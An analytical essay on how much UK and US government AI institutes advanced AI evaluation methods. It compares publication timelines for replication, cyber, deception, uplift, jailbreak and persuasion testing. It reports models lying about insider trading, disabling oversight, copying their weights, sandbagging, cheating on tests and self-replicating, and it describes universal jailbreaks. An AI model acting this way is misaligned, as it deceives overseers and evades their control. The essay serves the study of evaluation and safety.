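# How much government AI institutes contributed to the growth of AI evaluation science

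## What would it mean to say that government institutes made AI evaluation grow?

AI evaluation is the structured testing of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In early 2023, a few small teams at AI companies and non-profits tested the most capable models for the ability to cause severe harm. By the end of 2026, this work had become a research field with shared software, published guidance and ongoing debate about what makes a test valid and repeatable. "Evaluation science" refers to these methods and the evidence behind them.

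The United Kingdom and the United States each set up an institute in 2023 to test advanced models and advise officials on them, and other countries followed. The field of AI evaluation grew over nearly the same period as the institutes, so it is hard to tell how far they caused its growth and how far they joined a trend already under way.

### From task to score

The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed, described evaluation as assessing an advanced system's capabilities with a range of techniques. The simplest technique is a set of questions. The institute's researchers tracked how a set of language models did on 101 microbiology questions. Each question is a task, a marker judges each answer right or wrong, and the score is the share of right answers. Between 2021 and 2023, the score rose from about 5% to 60%.

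Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help to cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Question sets serve as a first screen, but a model that can answer questions about microbes may still be of little use to someone trying to grow a dangerous one. Red-teaming goes further, with experts probing what the model can do and whether its protections hold. Human uplift studies are more expensive still. Novices or computer-science undergraduates attempt parts of a harmful task using AI, and researchers measure whether the model helps them. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's account of the British institute, compares these studies to randomised controlled trials. Developers use much the same concept under another name. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes procedures for finding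 out whether a model could make it easier to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or advanced cyber threats, or has certain advanced autonomous behaviours.

Safeguard testing measures how much effort it takes to get past a model's protections against misuse. When the British institute ran such tests with the company Faculty AI in 2023, users got past the protections immediately with basic prompting, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

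In an agentic evaluation, the model pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, built one for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The researchers gave a language model a simulated job managing a fictional company's share portfolio, with tools for trading and sending email. They made the model aware that insider trading is illegal, pressured it with messages about possible bankruptcy, and then had a simulated colleague pass on an inside tip. The model bought the shares 70% of the time and frequently lied when its manager asked about the tip. The 70% score measures the rate of a behaviour in one staged scenario, and Apollo warned against reading it as an estimate of how often such conduct would occur in real use.

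Evaluators can run any of these tests after a model is released. Pre-deployment access is permission to run them earlier, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. The level of access varies. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), British officials first asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. They dropped the request when the companies refused, and tested through a chat interface instead.

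### Who does the testing

Developers, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their own models and report the results in a system card, a document released with the model. Several have also published a scaling policy (or frontier safety framework), a set of rules for which capabilities the company will test and what safeguards each result requires.

Third-party evaluators belong to neither industry nor government. The best known besides Apollo is METR, formerly ARC Evals, an American non-profit that concentrates on what models can do autonomously. Universities contribute methods and researchers, who often hold posts elsewhere at the same time. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that Yarin Gal would keep his post at Oxford when he became its research director that year. The Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists an institute at the University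 of New South Wales among the contributors to an international round of agent tests.

Government institutes are the newest groups in AI evaluation, and much of what appears under their name is joint work. For the demonstrations at Bletchley, for example, Apollo supplied the trading agent, and METR supplied material on an agent that attempted a phishing attack, some of it from a report METR had already published. Redwood Research contributed an experiment on using a weaker model to check a stronger one's code. Anyone counting the institute's output has to decide who gets credit for this work.

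### The institutes and their names

The British government set up its taskforce in the spring of 2023. In May, TIME reports, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to give it access to their models before release. It was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the Bletchley summit that November, and the AI Security Institute (also AISI) on 14 February 2025. It has never had legal power over the companies. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models.

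The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, followed a 2023 executive order. NIST (2024), the federal agency for measurement and standards, housed the institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for pre-deployment access. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a new purpose. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries.

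By the autumn of 2026 the centre, which most readers will know as CAISI, had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on draft guidance, uses the new abbreviation.

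The two belong to a wider group, founded in 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

### Four effects and a sum

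Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (November 2026) that an "organic ecosystem" had emerged around AISI and the Bletchley summit, and they named Apollo Research and Faculty AI among its members. Both organisations had supplied work for that summit, where the government launched AISI, so neither can owe its existence to the institute. Emerging "around" AISI could mean that they gained contracts, staff, attention or better access to models from it, or that they grew because of the same rise in public concern that produced AISI.

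Testing the claim requires saying what would have happened without the institutes. Their counterfactual contribution is the difference between that scenario and what actually happened. It has several parts, some of which may be positive and others negative.

Some evaluation work would not exist without the institutes, most likely tests that draw on a state's own knowledge. The AI Security Institute argues that state-backed evaluators can bring national-security expertise into an evaluation in a way that others cannot. The institutes sped up other work that would have happened later without them. The taskforce assembled its first research team in 11 weeks with a summit approaching, and such a deadline can bring forward projects that METR or a university had planned for the following year.

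An institute can also change what evaluators study without increasing the number of evaluations. For example, a team that would have tested models for social bias might take a government contract to test them for hacking skill instead. CAISI's change of remit in 2025 enabled it to cause this kind of shift.

Displacement is work lost elsewhere because an institute took the people, money or access that the work needed. The taskforce recruited researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Whether this displaced any evaluation work depends on what those researchers would have done otherwise. Some testing may have been lost if they would have worked for a third-party evaluator, but not if they would have spent the year making a company's models more capable.

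Against displacement stands the work that an institute induces in others. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, had users among other governments and leading developers within its first year, according to Ilott and Leung, and some of their tests might not have existed without it. Put together, the quantities make a sum:

**net contribution = the institute's output − what others would have done anyway − displaced work + work induced elsewhere**

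Suppose an institute completes 20 evaluations in its first year (all numbers here are invented). Other groups would have done 12 of these a year later. The institute's hiring and competition for access prevent 3 evaluations elsewhere, and its tools and grants lead other groups to do 4 that they would not otherwise have done.

| Invented figures | End of year one | End of year two |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's output | 20 | 20 |
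| Others would have done by then | 0 | −12 |
| Displaced | −3 | −3 |
| Induced | +4 | +4 |
| Net contribution | 21 | 9 |

The institute added 9 evaluations that would not otherwise have happened and brought another 12 forward by a year. Its measured contribution is therefore 21 evaluations at the end of the first year but only 9 a year later, though nothing about its work has changed. An advocate could correctly cite the first figure and a sceptic the second.

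The value of the 12 early evaluations depends on how fast AI is advancing. A year's lead would be only a convenience in a slow field, but in AI, a test that comes a year late may miss the models it was meant for because they are no longer in use. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. Getting the 12 evaluations early could plausibly matter more than the net 9.

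The result also depends heavily on how many of the 20 evaluations others would have done anyway, which nobody can observe. If they would have done 18, the net contribution falls from 9 to 3, and if they would have done 6, it rises to 15.

This method can count some evaluations twice and miss others. Suppose a researcher the institute hired would have carried out 2 of the 12 evaluations at a previous job. Those 2 are already included under "what others would have done anyway", so counting them again as displaced work would subtract them twice. If METR planned a test but AISI ran it first, METR's staff had time for something else, and any evaluation they did with that time should be counted as induced.

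Deciding what counts as the same evaluation is a harder problem. The taskforce justified its existence by saying that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". On that view, a developer's private test of its own model can't replace an outside test of the same capability, so fewer evaluations count as ones that "others would have done anyway". Someone who cares only whether the measurement exists will count many more. Better data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what evaluation is for. The calculation also gives every evaluation equal weight, whether it is a run of 101 questions or a trial with human volunteers.

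### Why the terms are hard to fill in

Researchers cannot isolate the institutes' effect by comparing countries that have one with countries that don't, because they all use the same models from the same few companies. If AISI finds a weakness and the developer repairs it, users everywhere get the repair, and anyone can download Inspect. Timing doesn't isolate the effect either. The institutes, the Bletchley summit and the developers' promises of access all came within about six months, so even if there were a sharp change in late 2023, researchers could not tell from the timing which of them had caused it.

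AI progress also gave everyone more reason to test. The jump from 5% to 60% on the microbiology questions happened between 2021 and 2023, almost entirely before AISI existed. AISI later reported rapid growth in cyber, biology, chemistry and software-engineering capabilities over two years of its own testing. Developers also had reason to test under their own rules. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that new models had crossed thresholds for capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the companies' internal frameworks. Once a test result can oblige a company to spend money on security, the company has a motive to improve the test, even without government involvement. A rise in evaluations after 2023 would therefore be equally consistent with growth driven by the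 institutes or by advances in the models.

The groups also influenced one another. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records. Some of what developers did under their own policies may therefore be partly due to government, and assuming that all of it would have happened anyway would understate the institutes' contribution. Outside evaluators influenced government too. Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, sat on the taskforce's first advisory board, and ARC Evals was among its first partners. The institutes started from some of the ideas of third-party evaluators, and by 2026 their international network was writing guidance for such evaluators.

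Even the institute's own output, which seems easy to measure, is only partly public. AISI keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests. TIME found that the institute often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Chronology is most useful for ruling out claims. Outside testing of unreleased models came before the British institute, AISI. By September 2023 the taskforce had recorded that ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, before release, to assess whether their systems could replicate and adapt autonomously. TIME's claim that tests for dangers such as biological attacks or models escaping control had been possible only inside the companies before AISI is therefore too broad. The order of events cannot show that the institutes caused what came afterwards, and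 it can mislead when people act in anticipation, as companies did in the weeks before the summit.

No country can serve as an untreated control, so the useful comparisons are between kinds of work. If a kind of test in which the institutes invested heavily grew much faster than one they left alone, that is some evidence of an effect. But the institutes did not choose at random. AISI's first plan gave priority to significant, plausible risks where it could build or borrow expertise. Developers and non-profits would have been most likely to expand into those same areas on their own, so a simple comparison will tend to overstate the institutes' effect.

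Interruptions to an institute's work come closer to an experiment, because something is taken away while much else stays the same. There were several in 2026. AISI lost early access to new American models for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in August (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In the US, CAISI stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Such episodes can show who depended on an institute at that moment. But a few weeks is too short for anyone else to hire a team and take over, which makes the institute look indispensable. Its software and published methods also stay in use, which hides part of its earlier contribution. The size of both distortions is unknown, and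 a break in 2026 is a poor guide to what would have happened if the institutes had never opened.

Testimony can explain things that other kinds of evidence miss, such as why a company ran a particular test or changed a safeguard, but the people giving it may have an interest in the answer. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) writes that government has a role in studying questions and developing mitigations that "may not otherwise happen", this is also a case for its own funding. Developers have reasons to be polite about a government they must deal with, and the institute has reasons to be polite about developers. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wants to preserve its relationships with the labs and that a voluntary system makes this hard to avoid. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust. One example is the taskforce's acknowledgement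 that ARC Evals had got to pre-release testing first. Another would be a developer's admission that an institute had found a serious flaw its own staff had missed.

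## What grew between 2023 and 2026, and who did it first?

In June 2023, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth began chairing the British taskforce, the government department behind it employed one AI researcher. Eleven months later, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which Hogarth wrote, reported more than 30. Such growth is easy to document, but it is harder to tell whether the institutes developed new kinds of tests or adopted ones that others had already devised.

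### Staff, money and models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees by May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI's undated *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, and an annual budget of £66 million.

CAISI is much smaller than AISI, though published comparisons disagree on how much. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding in mid-2026 at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times. In November the Associated Press report carried by ABC News put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The two funding comparisons differ because of a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 financial year, and a federal technology fund lent it another $10 million to spend over two years. IFP, a Washington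 think tank, counts half the loan, for a total of about $15 million. At the exchange rate in The New York Times' article, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times CAISI's funding with half the loan included and 8.8 times without it.

The newspaper's comparison of £360 million in British backing with $10 million for CAISI exaggerates the difference, because the British sum would cover about five and a half years at the current rate and the American sum covers one. CAISI is still short of money by any of these measures. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, but the administration requested $27 million for 2027.

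The non-profits had fewer resources. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding scheme, which is roughly a fifth of what AISI now gets each year. Apollo's insider-trading experiment, which ministers and company heads heard about at Bletchley, had three authors. Budgets and headcounts are therefore a poor guide to where new methods come from. AISI's budget and headcount also cover research on making models safer, not just testing them.

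Counts of tests have a different weakness. Ilott and Leung reported in November 2024 that AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports a total of more than 30 by December 2025. That is about 15 more in thirteen months, so the number of models tested per year hardly changed, even though the technical team had grown well beyond the 30 people it had in May 2024. Presumably the extra people tested each model more thoroughly and did other research, which a count of models doesn't measure.

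NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased. That figure looks larger than AISI's count of models, but one model can go through several evaluations, so it doesn't show that CAISI, with a third of AISI's staff, tested more models.

Publication counts are another possible measure, but they can mislead. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* lists 23 posts for 2024, 33 for 2025 and 41 for 2026 up to 26 October. Many of them announce partnerships or grants, and a post about a new benchmark counts the same as one about a new office. In June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer, but two people familiar with its work said the testing continued. A count of public reports would therefore show a collapse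 in American evaluation that summer, even if the amount of testing had not changed.

None of these numbers covers the whole field. Researchers' early descriptions of the field are a better sign of how far it came. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* said in October 2023 that testing models as agents was "in its infancy". Its account of dangerous autonomous behaviour relied mainly on one ARC Evals project with 12 tasks.

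### Copying themselves: autonomous replication

Publication dates allow a rough test of who led. For each method, one can measure the time between an early public example from outside government and AISI's published version. If others published first, the method did not need AISI to exist.

In August 2023, ARC Evals, the group that became METR, released *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a study of whether an AI agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. The researchers built four agents and gave them tasks ranging from finding a password in a file system to running a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. ARC Evals described the work as a pilot study for the evaluations that safe development would require.

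Developers took up the idea next. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) dates Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 1.0 to April 2024 and OpenAI's tests of two models to December 2024 and February 2025. Both companies broke replication into component tasks and found that their models could do few of the important ones.

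Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole process instead. An agent had to get onto a second machine, transfer its own code and model weights there, start the model, and leave a working copy that no longer depended on the original. They ran 32 models ten times each, and 11 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Most of the models had open weights, because a copied agent that relies on a company's server stops working when the company shuts the server down.

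In April 2025, AISI published its own suite, RepliBench, with 20 evaluations covering the stages of replication. Some test steps that the Fudan test left out, such as passing a bank-style identity check and buying computing time from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, gives results on 11 of these evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models exceeded 60%.

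That rise from 5% to 60% is growth in what models can do. AISI plots each result by the model's release date, so the chart would look much the same if AISI had run every test in 2025. AISI's contribution was to measure the trend on a fixed set of tasks. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and stay running. AISI concluded that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, which is a more cautious finding than the Fudan study's. The two findings are compatible because the Fudan agents had access to their own weights and a second machine.

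### Time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues. A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can finish half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. The researchers collected tasks of very different lengths, timed people on many of them, ran the models, and fitted a curve to the results:

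**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)**

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of 60 minutes and *b* equal to 1, a model would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was around an hour for the best model at the time.

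The AI Security Institute (AISI) applied the method to hacking and credited METR for it. In AISI's cyber tests, the horizon rose from under ten minutes for early-2023 models to over an hour for mid-2025 models, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI regards that doubling time as an upper limit. It relied on experts' estimates of how long each task takes. The result was close to METR's even though the tasks and the field were different, which made it less likely that METR's choice of tasks had produced the trend.

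Both organisations later found that progress had accelerated. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that horizons on cyber tasks were doubling faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. In November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time on its largely software tasks at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months.

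Evaluators usually cap how much computing an agent may use on a task. In the summer of 2026 the AI Security Institute made its own contribution to the method by showing that raising this cap changes how capable a model appears and how fast frontier models seem to improve. A time horizon therefore depends partly on the evaluator's budget, and an organisation that can pay for long runs will find abilities that a poorer one misses, even on the same tasks.

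### Simulated network attacks

Most early hacking tests were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model exploits a weakness in one program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Zhang, Perry and colleagues at Stanford assembled 40 of them from professional competitions for *Cybench* in August 2024. A real intrusion is longer, because the attacker has to get in, look around, move from machine to machine and take something out, and failure at any stage can end the attempt.

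University researchers ran this harder kind of test before AISI published on it. In January 2025, Singer, Lucas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, working with Anthropic, released *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*. They built ten simulated networks and found that popular models could not carry out the attacks by themselves. The models did much better when they could give high-level orders, such as "scan this network", that other software turned into commands.

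AISI's equivalents are its cyber ranges, networks of computers that imitate a target. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* described one with nine flags and gave results for the first three, each tested separately. Models found the easiest flag increasingly often but usually failed to find the other two. AISI then tested seven models on two purpose-built ranges in March 2026. One of its simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which The New York Times says would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Around the beginning of May, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to solve one of its multi-step simulations from start to finish.

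Within a few months, therefore, the best models could complete a test that almost no model had been able to pass. The longer test had to be built in advance, and AISI's resources plausibly mattered here, because a 32-step network needs a team to design it, keep it running and isolate it safely, while one expert can write a puzzle in a few days. The idea came from elsewhere, and Carnegie Mellon had shown that a university group with a company partner could also build ranges.

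### Deception and cheating

Apollo was well ahead in testing for deception, with its insider-trading scenario of November 2023. It extended the approach in December 2024 with *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, by Meinke, Schoen and colleagues. The researchers gave models a goal, let them find evidence that their developers wanted something different, and watched for covert action. Across six such evaluations, several leading models disabled oversight, tried to copy what they believed were their own weights, or deliberately did badly on a test.

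Sandbagging is deliberately doing badly on a test. It threatens evaluation as a whole, since a model that hides an ability will look safe. The AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on detecting it. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own past test runs for signs that a model had reasoned about underperforming and found none, although a few models noticed that they were in a test and behaved differently. The search relied on what models wrote as they worked, so it could have missed sandbagging that left no written trace. AISI also tried reading signs of deception from models' internal activity, which worked well on small models and less well on a larger one doing a complicated task. In December 2025 AISI compared ten detection methods in an "auditing game", in which one team prepares models that hide their abilities and another tries to identify them.

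Related tests check whether models cheat. In July 2026 AISI published results from cyber tasks whose rules banned certain shortcuts. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports 475 runs for each of five models. Claude Mythos Preview broke the rules least often, in 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 most often, in 14.1%. Some models searched the web for answers, and others got around the limits of their test environment. When AISI asked the models about this behaviour afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

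With 475 runs, a rate near 10% has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference between GPT-5.5 at 11.4% and GPT-5.6-Sol at 12.6% could easily be chance. The difference between the highest and lowest rates probably isn't. METR described the same general problem a year earlier, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), after catching models exploiting flaws in its scoring code. AISI's study measured how often the behaviour occurred in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, using one definition.

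### Biological uplift

Two early uplift studies, which compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet, appeared in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, working for the American research organisation RAND, asked teams to plan a biological attack and had experts score the plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* reported that access to a model made no statistically significant difference. OpenAI described its trial of 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Participants with access to GPT-4 were slightly more accurate, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

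AISI was running uplift studies by November 2024 and published a clear positive result in December 2025. Non-experts had to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The group with a frontier model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If, hypothetically, 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the AI group did, which is 3.4 times the success rate.

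The AI Security Institute scored AI-generated protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the protocol lacks an essential component. It then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to validate the scale. The institute also reports, without giving figures, that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

The difference from January 2024 is probably due more to better models than to better studies. Results from AISI's question sets support this. Specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Models scored lower than the specialists in 2022 but now score up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the specialists' score.

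Laboratory checks are expensive and require people permitted to handle sensitive biological information, so a government may be well suited to this work. Still, RAND and OpenAI each designed a controlled study before AISI published one. AISI could still contribute a series of such measurements on new models.

### Testing safeguards

In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used a computer search to find strings of characters that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Such a string is a jailbreak, and one that works across many different harmful requests is a universal jailbreak. Strings found using openly available models also worked on several companies' commercial products.

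AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, but its more useful measurement is how long they take to find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first using a public method, and more than seven hours to break the second using a new one. In 2026 Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that the team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

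Measuring the hours experts need to break a model's safeguards allows comparisons that a simple "broken" or "not broken" does not. It is a rough measure, because the time depends on the expert and a published technique can cut the next attacker's time to minutes. The AI Security Institute found that protection varied greatly between companies and was usually much weaker outside biology. With the security company Gray Swan, it also found that more capable models were barely harder to attack. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness, so a company's spending and effort on defences seem to matter far more.

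University researchers invented attacks throughout this period, and AISI continued to do so too. In February 2026 it released Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Its distinctive contribution was to apply a common measure to rival companies' defences, with the companies' cooperation.

### Persuasion experiments

Researchers measured whether models can change people's minds before AISI published on it. In March 2024, Salvi and colleagues released *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, in which 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. That June, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, an academic group centred on Oxford, released *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*. They showed about 26,000 people short political messages from 24 models.

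Hackenburg then led AISI's study, which appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December. More than 76,000 people took part. They talked with a model about a political issue, and the researchers compared how much their views changed with the change in a control group. Larger models were more persuasive. Extra training aimed at persuasion had a bigger effect than size and could make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger one. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, especially instructions to fill the conversation with facts.

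An experiment that varies the model, its training and its instructions needs many participants because it has to divide them among many conditions. With 100 conditions (again an invented figure), 76,000 people would give 760 per condition, and 820 people would give about eight. A small study can show that a model persuades people, but not which feature of the model is responsible.

In a follow-up from AISI and Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), models out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

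Persuasion research is the best evidence that AISI's scale made a difference, but its advantage over university work was smaller than the headline figure suggests. An earlier study by the Oxford-centred group, also led by Hackenburg, had a third as many participants as AISI's. Without AISI, Hackenburg might well have run a larger conversational study at Oxford, though later or with fewer participants than AISI's.

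### What the order of publication can settle

| Method | Early public example | AISI's published version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | ARC Evals, August 2023 | April 2025 | 20 months |
| Time horizons | METR, March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months |
| Multi-step network attacks | Singer and colleagues, January 2025 | December 2025 | 11 months |
| Deception | Apollo, November 2023 | November 2025 | 24 months |
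| Biological uplift | RAND and OpenAI, January 2024 | December 2025 | 23 months |
| Safeguard testing | Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months |
| Persuasion | Salvi and colleagues, March 2024 | July 2025 | 16 months |

AISI came later in all seven cases, by a median of 16 months. This is fairly strong evidence that government institutes did not invent the field's main methods. It would be unfair to extend this to everything they did, because these seven are the best-known methods, which tend to be old. AISI describes SandboxEscapeBench, its March 2026 test of whether agents can break out of their closed environments, as the first systematic benchmark of its kind.

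The gaps between publication dates also overstate how late AISI was in doing the work, because it withholds sensitive findings. By May 2024, almost a year before RepliBench appeared, it had tested five leading models, including for their abilities as agents. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that AISI replaced the models' names with colours. Its uplift studies were under way at least 13 months before it published the result on virus protocols.

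Some of these methods had several independent inventors. RAND and OpenAI designed their uplift studies separately and published them within weeks of each other. Researchers at several universities developed persuasion experiments, partly because psychologists had long run similar ones with human speakers. Many groups were looking for jailbreaks in 2023. If any one of these teams had not existed, the field would have lost little time.

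Five organisations published replication tests in under two years, but most of that work was connected. ARC Evals already had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic when it released its pilot, and Pan and colleagues say they followed the companies' evaluation protocol. Work on time horizons depended even more on a single source, since AISI took its method directly from METR. METR, the small non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, may have been the hardest organisation to replace in these two areas.

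No method in the table needed an institute's scale or expertise to get started. Some later versions probably did need resources that few other organisations had: the 76,000-person persuasion experiment, the 20-hour network attack, the laboratory checks and the timed attacks on rival companies' safeguards. Money alone would have been enough for the persuasion experiment, and a university or foundation could have supplied it. It is harder to imagine anyone else running the safeguard comparisons, because competing companies had to let the same outsiders attack their defences.

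The first group to do something may not have been necessary to the field's growth, and this applies to METR and Apollo as much as to AISI. Google DeepMind was testing for replication eight months after ARC Evals published, and it might have devised similar tasks without that example. Later work can also be necessary, because a published method may be used once and then abandoned, while decisions about new models depend on someone running it again each time a model appears. AISI's testing of more than 30 models may therefore matter more than its place in the table.

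## Would developers' own safety policies have produced the same work?

AI developers have promised in their scaling policies to keep testing new models themselves. If they would have made and kept those promises without government involvement, much of the institutes' repeated testing would have happened anyway.

### From threshold to safeguard

A scaling policy commits a developer to setting a threshold for a dangerous ability, testing its models for that ability, adding a safeguard if a model crosses the threshold, and testing again as its models improve. METR developed the idea while it was still called ARC Evals, and its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains what a good policy should cover, including opportunities for outsiders to criticise it.

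Anthropic (2023) published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. The threshold for replication was 50% success overall on a list of tasks that Anthropic developed in consultation with ARC Evals. A model also met the threshold if it could reach 50% after extra work costing less than 1% of its original training. Testers therefore had to try to draw out abilities that a model did not show at first.

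Anthropic's threshold for weapons has led to both testing and safeguards. Under the 2025 wording, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces, a model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic uses indirect tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran uplift trials with novices, checked how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the level 3 safeguards for the relevant models, including software that screens users' requests and the model's answers.

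In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests, which meant it could no longer argue that the risk was low but did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Even so, one threshold had led the company to move from question sets to uplift trials to laboratory work, roughly the path that AISI's biology testing took.

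### The case for the developers

The dates support the case that developers' own policies would have produced the same work. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report* on 5 February 2024 that the British institute had begun testing models before release. By then, Anthropic's policy was about 20 weeks old and OpenAI's was seven weeks old. The American institute had no access agreements until August 2024, when all three policies existed.

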